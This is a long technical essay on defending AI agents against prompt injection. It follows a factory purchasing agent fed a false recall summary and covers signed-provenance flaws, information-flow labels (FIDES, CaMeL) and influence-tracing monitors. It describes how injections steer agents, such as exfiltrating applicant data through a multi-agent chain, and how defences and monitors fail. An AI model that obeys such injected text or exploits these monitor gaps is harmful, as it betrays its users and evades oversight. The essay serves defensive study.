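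Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) describes a different weakness in the specification, which lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket, signed the picture with the entire file excluded, and edited in the winning numbers after the draw. The signature and the earlier timestamp both stayed valid because they covered an empty string. None of the verification tools Buchanan tried reported anything unusual.

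Golaszewski and colleagues found a milder case in Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves a photograph's location outside the hash, so anyone can change the location without changing the hash. C2PA allows exclusions partly so that people can remove private details like this. Some file formats also need exclusions, such as PNG, whose checksums change when software inserts the manifest. Buchanan therefore proposes that the specification list which parts of each format a signer may exclude, and that validators reject any other exclusion.

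For text, that rule would be simple. A hash can't cover the manifest that contains it, so a manifest inside a text has to exclude its own characters, but it has no obvious need to exclude more. The factory's software could reject any notice whose exclusions include readable words, and could also require a revocation check.

C2PA doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to these critics. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.5 came out only a week after Buchanan's lottery demonstration, which left little time for a fix. C2PA's older guidance for developers advises against removing manifests, but that advice doesn't bind websites that don't use the standard.

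### W3C PROV and HTTP message signatures

Two other standards cover parts of the same problem. W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013, is a vocabulary for describing how something was produced. It distinguishes entities (such as the notice and the summary), activities (such as extraction) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A PROV record can describe the summary as derived from the extracted text, the article as quoting the notice, and the notice as the primary source.

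PROV describes rewriting and quotation in more detail than a list of ingredients does. But it includes no signatures, so anyone who can edit the record can fabricate a credible history. A developer could prevent this by storing PROV records inside a signed manifest or a protected log.

HTTP message signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, protect a message sent between two programs. The manufacturer's server could sign selected parts of its response, such as the status code and some headers. The signature covers the notice only if a signed header contains a hash of the body. Proxies can change unsigned headers without breaking the signature.

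An ordinary secure connection already assures the scraper that it has reached the manufacturer's site, but gives it no proof to show anyone else. A signed response provides that proof if the scraper stores and passes on the complete response. If it passes on only the extracted text, the factory faces the same mismatch as with Content Credentials.

| Standard | What it records | Signed? | After the trade site rewrites the notice |
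|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Origin, edits and ingredients of one item | Yes | The trade site must sign a new manifest |
| W3C PROV | Relations between items, processes and responsible parties | No | The trade site can describe the rewrite, but a reader must trust the description |
| HTTP message signatures | Chosen parts of one message | Yes | The signature still covers only the original response |

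Signatures are most useful when the agent can't fetch the notice from the manufacturer's website, for instance because the site is down or has removed it.

### Legal duties to keep provenance data

European law covers attaching provenance data more fully than preserving it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had four more months to comply. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that a draft code of practice encourages providers to record which system made the content, when, and what it did to existing material.

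How this applies to plain text is less settled. Constable and Hadley reported in January that Microsoft would argue for leaving plain text out of enforcement. Even with a perfectly marked summary, the factory would know only that a model had written it, not whether the batch numbers came from the manufacturer or the stranger.

The EU's Digital Services Act applies further along the chain, to very large platforms and search engines. It requires them to reduce serious risks and lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one possible, but not compulsory, measure. The European Commission's guidelines on elections recommend that a label stay with content when users reshare it on the same platform. They don't require the platform to leave a manifest in the file or to pass the manifest to an outside scraper.

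A 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data or signatures from content where they can feasibly keep them. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers social media, file-sharing and messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated text as well as images, and forbid anyone to maliciously remove the labels.

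These laws would do little for the recall notice. The European and Chinese duties apply to artificially generated content, but a person at the manufacturer wrote the notice. California's rule might protect a signed copy on a large social network, but a trade news site or a scraping service would probably fall outside it and could legally remove the signature.

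## Labelling data inside the agent and deciding when trust may be raised

A signature on the recall notice usually no longer matches once the notice has been republished, so most of what the factory's agent reads will arrive with no proof of who wrote it. The agent's software can still record which tool each piece of text came through and what the agent later did with it. Information-flow control uses these records to limit the agent's actions. The software labels each input, gives anything derived from several inputs the least trusted label among them, and checks the labels before the agent takes any consequential action.

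An integrity label marks how far the developer trusts the sources of a piece of data. A source is a tool that brings outside data in, such as a web fetcher. A sink is a tool whose use has consequences, such as one that sends email or cancels orders. Low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs, a rule for sinks that *SPA* (2026) traces back to Biba. An ordinary program checks this, so a model misled by an injection can't override the check.

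The same labelling method can also protect secrets. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data a second label that lists who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

### One web page lowers everything after it

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to deal with the valve recall and then reorder packing tape from the usual supplier. The software labels the manager's message trusted. The agent fetches the recall summary, which the software labels untrusted because it came from the web.

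The model reads the whole conversation, including the summary, to choose its next step. The software can't determine which words influenced the model's answer, so it has to label the answer untrusted. If the factory's policy requires trusted input for every order and cancellation, the software blocks the cancellations and the order for replacement valves. It also blocks the order for packing tape, which has nothing to do with the recall. That order would have gone through if the agent had placed it before reading the summary.

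Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant injections in the data. They added these labels and checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and tested it without attacks. Its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. The rate hardly fell on travel tasks, because the policy allowed the agent to use many travel tools after reading untrusted text.

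Security researchers use the term "label creep" for this spread of restrictive labels. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of agents that share a task. Their labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but both kinds of label combine in the same way. The simulation used no language model. Dividing the tools among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. Even an ideal layout, with direct links between exactly the agents that needed to communicate, could not reliably prevent it.

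### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a system called FIDES to reduce this problem. It keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's next step. In the recall case it would work like this:

1. The planner asks for the recall summary.
2. The summary has a lower label than the conversation, so the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
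3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the batch numbers. The software stores the answer in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planner calls the cancellation tool and gives it the name of the second variable.
5. The software fills in the batch numbers, checks the labels of the call and its contents against the policy, and runs the call or refuses it.

The planner never reads the summary, so the conversation stays trusted and the tape order goes through. The stranger's instruction to switch suppliers might fool the second model, but that model can't order anything.

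The policy determines what happens to the false batch numbers. If it checks only that no untrusted text influenced the choice of tool, the agent cancels the orders for batches 341 to 400. If it also requires trusted batch numbers, the software refuses the whole list, including the batches the manufacturer did recall. Costa and colleagues note that the policies they tested don't check the contents of tool calls, so under those policies the agent would probably act on the stranger's numbers.

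FIDES can also label the parts of a result separately. The planner might see an email's date while the body stays in a variable. Chinaei's monitor also labels individual fields, ranking data on five levels from tool descriptions up to system instructions. If a contact record has a trusted name and an untrusted email address, the agent may use the name, but the monitor stops it from sending email to the address. By default, all the data a consequential call depends on must rank at least as high as trusted tool output. Chinaei points out that field labels only help if whoever connects the tool assigns them, because otherwise every field inherits the label of the whole record.

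If the labels and policy are right, FIDES blocks forbidden tool calls whatever the model writes. For secrets, the guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a tool call, so an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent uses. FIDES also doesn't guarantee that the second model's answers are correct. A malicious email could, for example, make that model return an empty summary.

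No injection succeeded in the AgentDojo tests when FIDES ran with its policy checks on, compared with 21 when the checks were off and 152 against an unprotected agent. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, the full system failed three times. The researchers had also labelled every field that any AgentDojo injection targets as untrusted. This was a fair way to test enforcement, but developers have no list of where real attacks will appear.

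The protection substantially reduced task completion. On a simple average across the four environments, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% under the same checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The second model also adds time and cost, which the researchers had not tried to reduce.

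### CaMeL writes its plan before reading anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter division in 2025 with their system CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. It checks these records, called capabilities, before each tool call.

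CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, which didn't track where values came from. Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. Under Willison's design, an attacker who can edit the notes can't change the plan but can replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require it to get the user's approval before sending anything.

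*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one. If the factory's program orders valves only from the manufacturer, a comment on a web page can't add an order to another supplier. The comment can still add batches to the list the program reads, and only the capability checks can stop the agent from cancelling those orders.

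Planning in advance accounts for much of the protection. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that the program for the user's task would never contain, so the plan alone would normally defeat it. But when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL, with its policy checks off, wrote a program that could carry out whatever kind of instruction the file contained, which made an attack possible again.

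*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later reruns confirmed the security but found much larger drawbacks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. When Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

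Garby and colleagues also found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks labels. If a program changes a variable only when some secret condition holds, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL leaves its label as it was. More seriously for the factory, CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a longer string, so a program could accidentally remove the label from the stranger's batch numbers by putting them into a sentence. The researchers built their own system on a mathematically verified interpreter to rule out such errors.

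### Tasks that need a new plan along the way

A plan written in advance works only if the planner can foresee the necessary steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks whose steps can't all be foreseen. The agent has to revise its plan as it learns more, and every task includes at least one useful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page that buyers must log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. CaMeL also blocked every attack, but that means little because it completed no tasks.

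Li and colleagues blame the fixed program. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, which helps explain why CaMeL does better on that benchmark. The recall could easily cause the same problem. If the manufacturer's notice asked buyers to register their serial numbers before ordering replacements, a program written before anyone had read the notice would probably omit that step.

The score of zero may also partly reflect the test's setup. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL is meant to ask the user when its policy won't accept a value. *AutoDojo* and *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) both cite the zero, but those citations don't add new measurements.

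Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, has since worked with Peters-Gill and colleagues on a version for groups of agents. They found that the reduction in completed tasks tended to shrink as models improved, and was modest for the strongest ones. This partly answers the criticism, but they used other benchmarks, and even an excellent planner can't write a step for an instruction it can't anticipate. A system that revises its plan may be a better compromise. DRIFT, which plans in advance but checks departures from the plan as they arise, completed 30% of the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o when there were no attacks, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

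### Ways to raise a label

If labels can only fall, an agent that reads the web can soon do very little. Developers therefore need endorsement, which is a deliberate, checked decision to raise a piece of data's integrity label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) limits endorsement to a defined purpose. The factory could endorse the manufacturer's notice as evidence of which batches to return, but not as a basis for choosing where to buy replacements.

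Garby and colleagues tested how much endorsement helps. In their system, the planner has to write each endorsement into the program before the agent reads any outside data, so injected text can't add one. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. The samples were small, but some of the tasks are impossible without endorsement because they require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds.

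The attacker succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program had endorsed those contents without comparing them with anything. An endorsement gives little protection unless it is based on something the attacker couldn't have written.

| Check | What it can restore | How it can fail |
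|---|---|---|
| Fetching the original | Integrity, by bypassing the intermediaries | The address came from the untrusted text, or someone has altered the original |
| Verifying a signature | Integrity since the signing | The signer is not the manufacturer, the key was stolen, or the notice is out of date |
| Restricting a model's output to fixed values | Nothing about the answer, though it keeps injected sentences from the planner | The attacker makes the model choose the wrong value |
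| A check outside the model | Integrity of values that match a trusted record | False values pass because they look valid |
| Human approval | Authority for the action | The person approves out of habit, or has seen only the false text |

These checks can show at most that the list is the manufacturer's, not that the manufacturer listed the right batches.

Fetching the original notice suits the recall best. The agent should take the web address from the factory's supplier records, because a link in the summary could lead to a page the stranger made. The summary keeps its low label, and the agent uses the batch numbers from the fetched notice instead. This notice also comes from the web, so the factory needs a rule, set in advance, that the recall page at that address is trusted for batch numbers. The rule should cover only the notice, in case the page also carries customers' comments.

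If the agent has to rely on a signature instead, the software should endorse only the exact text the signature covers, not the article around it. The endorsed notice still has no authority to direct the agent.

FIDES can restrict a model's output by recording how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A policy can allow short answers from untrusted pages while refusing free text, because a single "yes" leaves no room for an injected instruction. But the attacker may still control the answer. If the agent asks separately whether each of 400 batches was recalled, the answers carry up to 400 bits, enough for the attacker to dictate any list of recalled batches.

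Restricted answers are therefore safest when every option is harmless, such as when the agent chooses a folder for the notice. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

Chinaei argues that anything that raises trust must sit outside the language model and resist manipulation. Permission to raise a label should also be limited to particular values or transformations. A small program that compares a supplier's name with the factory's approved list meets both conditions. A program that only checks whether the batch numbers appear in the factory's purchase records would be much weaker, because the factory may well have bought batches 341 to 400.

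Injection detectors are a weak basis for raising trust because they compare text with patterns of past attacks, not with a trusted record. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might raise a document's label after such a check, but they warn against weakening the guarantees too far. Willison considers even 99% accuracy a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Sequeira and Iqbal combined learned patterns, a list of known values and a model acting as judge. Their system blocked 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and let through about one in eighteen. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets such detectors block an action or refer it for review, but never approve it.

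The purchasing manager can authorise a cancellation, but a manager who has read only the summary knows no more about the recall than the agent does. People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. The factory's software should therefore request approval rarely and show the evidence, for instance that the manufacturer's notice lists batches 310 to 340 and only a web summary mentions 341 to 400.

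The approval should cover only the list the manager saw. *Agent libOS* has a similar rule for releasing confidential data. Each release works once, for one exact message, one receiving tool and one version of the source data. If an approval to cancel orders worked the same way, any change to the batch list would require a new approval.

### Why a clean-looking summary keeps its low label

A summary keeps the lowest trust label among its inputs, because summarising content doesn't verify it. The summary can look much safer than the page it came from, especially if the summarising model has dropped a stranger's command to switch suppliers, but nobody has checked its batch numbers against the manufacturer's.

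Software can lose this label when one agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

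The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted. The coordinator's program then placed the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request like a user's instructions. It read the injection as part of its task and sent the applicants' details to the outside address. CaMeL had worked as designed in all three agents, but the label was lost when the text passed between them. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

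The proposed protocol sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. On the paper's own benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the new protocol. The last two figures are close, but an attacker who knew about the weakness in using CaMeL separately could target it.

### Where outside records stop and inside labels begin

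A signed manifest normally stays with the file, but the tool that fetches the file for an agent usually passes on plain text. The agent's software labels that text when the tool returns it, based on which tool it came from. In the recall example, the manufacturer's signed notice, an honest copy and the summary at the end of four hops would all get the same "untrusted" label. If the factory instead marked its news service as trusted, it would also be trusting everyone whose words the service republishes.

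Research on agents tends to start after content has crossed this boundary. Sequeira and Iqbal assume that retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that software can work them out. Their assumption is fairly realistic for email, because mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but less so for a web page, which can have many authors. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues note that research on attribution usually takes each source as given. They also found few reports of records that would reveal tampering, so the agent's own log may be poor evidence for anyone outside the factory.

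A single label for a whole page also doesn't record who could write each part. Li and colleagues criticise AgentDojo for planting an injection in the main text of an honest person's website. In AgentDyn's version, the attacker can write only in the advertising banner, as an outsider realistically could. If the fetching tool labelled the main text and the banner separately, an agent could trust the main text more. In the recall chain, however, the scraper has already discarded the layout separating the article from the comment.

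FIDES already supports more detailed labels. A tool can attach a label to a whole result or to any part of it, and the label can list everyone who might have written the text. A fetching tool could check the manifest before removing it, label the notice "manufacturer", and label each comment "anyone". Costa and colleagues didn't test this, but it wouldn't require changing how their labels combine.

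The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, could carry such labels between companies' products. Chinaei's monitor already sits between the agent and its MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. But the people who connect the tools choose the labels, and they may know little about how a server obtained its text.

If servers supplied the labels, a malicious one could mark its own output as trusted. The agent's software could safely accept a server's warning that some text is untrusted, but it should raise a label only on evidence it can check itself, such as a signature together with the exact text it covers. Chinaei similarly puts tool descriptions on the lowest of the five levels because servers write those too.

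Even complete and honest labels would leave the recall summary marked "anyone". They would mainly be useful there for showing the agent which original to fetch, as a manifest's list of ingredients does.

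## Tracing influence when a model rewrites the text

The packing-tape order lost its trusted label only because the software couldn't determine whether the recall summary had influenced it. If the software could show that the summary had no effect, the order could keep the trusted label of the manager's request.

In ordinary programs, taint tracking traces influence by following each value from one memory location to the next. A language model breaks that trail when it rewords a value, such as turning "batches 341 to 400" into "the next sixty batches". A program that searches the output for the original string finds nothing and wrongly treats the output as clean. Marking everything the model writes as affected avoids that mistake, but the label no longer distinguishes the tape order from the cancellations. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) argues that these are the only two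 choices without some account of how text passes through a model.

Costa and colleagues, who chose the second option for FIDES, accept that it may be too conservative. They mention the alternative of finding the messages that influenced an answer, regenerating the answer from those messages alone, and labeling it accordingly. If the agent still ordered the tape after reading only the manager's request, the order could count as trusted. This requires extra model runs and a way to find the influential messages.

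### Reworded content and changed decisions

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of influence. In explicit propagation, content from a source reaches a sink, possibly in new words. In implicit control, the source changes whether the agent uses a sink, or which one it uses, but none of the source's content appears in the call. The test for implicit control is to replace the source with neutral text and see whether the call disappears or changes.

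If the agent cancels orders for "the next sixty batches", the stranger's claim has reached the sink in different words. But suppose the stranger writes that the manufacturer has run out of replacement valves, and the agent orders from the factory's second approved supplier instead. The order contains only part numbers and quantities from the factory's own records, so comparing it with the comment would not show that the comment caused the order.

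Many injections can be traced by matching text because the attacker has to supply a detail, such as an address, that reappears in the agent's call. In one of Cai and colleagues' own examples of implicit control, the attacker's web address appears in both the poisoned page and the resulting call. False claims are harder to trace because they can redirect an agent without supplying any part of the call.

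### Matching words

The simplest method is to look for shared words. In the canary study, Wang compared each value that the agent passed to a tool with everything that earlier tools and memory had returned, ignoring words shorter than four characters. The program recorded a link if at least three words matched or the matches covered at least 20% of the value. It correctly reconstructed the injection's path in all 22 compromised runs and made no false attributions.

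However, the injections were explicit, and a run counted as compromised only if the tracking code reached an outgoing call, so every compromised run had some copied text to find. The rule would skip the false batch numbers, because "341" and "400" have only three characters. It could also link a genuine recall summary to almost any other page about the same valves, because three longer words in common are enough.

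A correct link also doesn't show that anything went wrong. In some attacks, the agent sent the report its user wanted and then sent a second one to the attacker. Wang's rule correctly traced both reports to the same memory record, but this did not show which one the user had authorised.

### NeuroTaint compares meanings and removes sources

Cai and colleagues built a program called NeuroTaint that analyses the log of a finished run. It first builds a graph connecting each source to the later calls it could have affected, including calls in later sessions. For each sink, it then looks for evidence in five steps and stops when it finds some:

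1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for wording that the source and the call share. The shared sequence normally has to be at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
3. It compares meanings by converting both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how similar they are.
4. It divides a long source into chunks and compares each one, because a single planted sentence has little effect on the meaning of a whole page.
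5. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the call.

The last step can detect implicit control, but it relies on the language model to predict from the altered history what the agent would have done. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate. NeuroTaint removes only one source at a time. If two websites carry the same false batch numbers, removing either leaves the other in place, so the test could wrongly find that neither influenced the agent.

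Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source influenced the sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the system flags.

| Scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES | Real influence? |
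|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content passes through several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 | Yes |
| Source affects only the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 | Yes |
| Source and sink both occur but are unconnected | 140 | 1 | 94 | No |
| Sink's text is only on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 | No |

The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves because they knew of none that labelled influence. They fixed the labels before comparing the systems, but the same team decided what counted as influence and designed the detector. On two older benchmarks that label only unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same.

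The comparison also disadvantages FIDES, which is meant to block forbidden calls, not explain them. Cai and colleagues treated any path from a source to a sink as a claim of influence, which explains most of FIDES's false alarms. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them, and this accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Excluding those four frameworks would raise its F1 to about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's.

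NeuroTaint flagged all 14 cases where the texts merely shared a topic, which is its most important weakness for the factory. The manufacturer's notice and the stranger's comment are about the same valves, so NeuroTaint might well attribute a correct cancellation to both.

The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. The stronger model resisted some attacks before they reached a sink, but the benchmark counted those scenarios as real influence, so the lower recall doesn't mean NeuroTaint became much worse at finding influence.

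The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per step, but it runs after the agent has finished. It could help the factory work out why the agent cancelled an order, but it could not stop the cancellation.

### Agent-Sentry counts untrusted hops

Sequeira and Iqbal designed Agent-Sentry to check actions before they run. It records the provenance of each argument in a tool call, such as a recipient or an amount. The agent must report where every argument came from and whether it copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it. Software removes these reports before the tool runs and uses them to build a graph.

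Each action goes through up to three layers of checks:

- A classifier compares the action's place in the graph with patterns from earlier harmless and malicious runs. One version uses machine learning and the other uses hand-written detectors.
- If the classifier is unsure, a program checks whether sensitive values are on a list from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources.
- If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

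The classifier doesn't interpret the retrieved text, so rewording an injection should make little difference. In a test of three styles of injection, the system blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks.

One measure in the machine-learning version is untrusted hop depth, the longest run of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind a value. A value from the user or a trusted tool has depth 0. A value from an untrusted tool has a depth one greater than the highest depth among the arguments used to call that tool. If a value has several sources, its depth is the highest that any of them gives.

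Suppose the purchasing agent searches the web for the recall, opens a page, looks up the affected orders and cancels them:

| Call | Argument | Where the argument came from | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (untrusted) | Search terms | The manager's request | 0 |
| Page fetch (untrusted) | Web address | The search results | 1 |
| Order lookup in the factory's records (trusted) | Batch numbers | The fetched page | 2 |
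| Order cancellation | Order numbers | The order lookup | 0 |

Normal web browsing, such as searching for a page and then opening it, gives every fact on that page a depth of two, which Sequeira and Iqbal describe as a sign of a laundered injection, as they do any greater depth. The version with hand-written detectors handles this better because it gives a warning only when the depth exceeds the maximum seen in harmless runs.

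The fall to zero in the last row is a more serious problem. If the page contained the stranger's false batch numbers, those numbers determined which orders the lookup returned. But the order numbers came directly from the factory's records, so by this measure they look as safe as numbers the manager had typed.

Hop depth also counts only retrievals within the agent's own run. The fetched page's text may have passed through the trade site, the aggregator, the scraper and the summarising model, but opening the page still adds only one hop. The manufacturer's original notice, found through the same search, would have the same depth of two. Hop depth therefore can't replace a record of the aggregation chain.

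Agent-Sentry's 94.3% block rate comes from the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. Sequeira and Iqbal report in their abstract and results that the system allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on these benchmarks, but they give 95.4% in their introduction. The 95.1% figure is probably correct because it matches the detailed comparison.

Both results came from a system that had learned its patterns and its list of known values from the runs used to test it. On runs it had not seen, the same version allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks. When the researchers fitted it only to their own, larger benchmark, it allowed 79.1% and blocked 95.0%. These are better estimates of how it would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

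The third layer would probably miss the stranger's batch numbers. It looks for values that come from a command or a claim of authority, but it accepts values from ordinary descriptive text, and a false statement about a recall reads like ordinary description. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the layer also won't reliably stop a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number on it.

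Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent to report its own sources, though an injection may already have misled the agent. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues distinguish relations that the surrounding software logs from those inferred later and those the agent declares. They consider declarations the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use.

Sequeira and Iqbal reduce this risk with several checks. If the agent says it copied a value from a trusted source, the software confirms that the value appears there. It also searches earlier untrusted results for each value. Both checks look for exact text, so an agent that reworded a value and misreported its source could pass them. They suggest that a separate model could track provenance instead.

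### Scoring passages by removing them

Other methods look inside a single model call to find which passages led to the output. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much less likely a proposed action becomes when they remove part of the input. For an action Y, the full input C and a part X, the score is

Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to ordering from the stranger's supplier. Without the manager's request, the probability falls to 0.40, so the request scores log(0.80/0.40), or 0.69. Without the web summary, it falls to 0.02, so the summary scores log(0.80/0.02), or 3.69. At its default setting, CausalArmor flags any untrusted passage that scores higher than the user's request. A second model then removes instructions from the passage, the software hides any reasoning the agent did after reading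 it, and the agent chooses again.

These probabilities are often unavailable from commercial models, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model. In a test where the attacker could read the conversation and tailor each injection to it, CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Without attacks, the completion rate fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%, though the agent took 38% longer. The researchers warn that attackers might spread an injection over several passages so that no single passage scores highly.

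The method assumes that in normal use, the user's request has more influence on important actions than outside text does. The recall task doesn't fit this assumption. The manager asks the agent to cancel orders for recalled valves but doesn't list the batches, so even a correct cancellation depends on the notice. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) makes a similar assumption when it describes harmless data flows as staying within trusted domains.

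### When legitimate influence looks like an attack

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with 24 matched cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The transfer is identical each time, but Alice's account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. Moving the information to the tool's response made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models.

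On average, this harmless change moved the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. The score was still somewhat useful, since unauthorised actions looked worse overall. But a threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

Ahad and colleagues had to reconstruct CausalArmor's score from its published description because the code was unavailable. A false alarm may also do little harm in CausalArmor because it tries to preserve the facts in a flagged passage. This helps explain how it could complete nearly as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Their results are a stronger argument against blocking every action influenced by outside text than against CausalArmor itself.

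The researchers also tested two other defences. One, described in *AgentWatcher* (2026), is a monitor that finds influential text and checks it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions. In a separate test, it cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero but reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

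*AttriGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the agent would make the same call if outside text had less control over it. In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 of these runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it.

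In 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked the attacker's action, the agent still did what the user wanted. In all nine cases where it wrongly blocked an authorised action, the user never got the result. If the factory used such a system, it could check a blocked cancellation with the manager instead of leaving the agent to find another way.

### Faster tracing through attention

Removing passages one at a time takes a lot of computation when the input is long. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a framework for investigating attacks in long documents, which the researchers divided into 100-word passages. The framework can use several existing scoring methods, including Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over different combinations of the other passages.

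*AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. AgentWatcher also uses attention weights, which it calculates in a single pass through a model. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) trains a system to recognise which patterns of attention indicate the passage that guided a decision, rather than treating the weights themselves as an explanation.

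A model can attend to a passage without using it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state so that it held a false belief about the topic of a request. The model's attention to the real topic rose to 2.0 to 3.4 times its normal level but no longer affected the answer.

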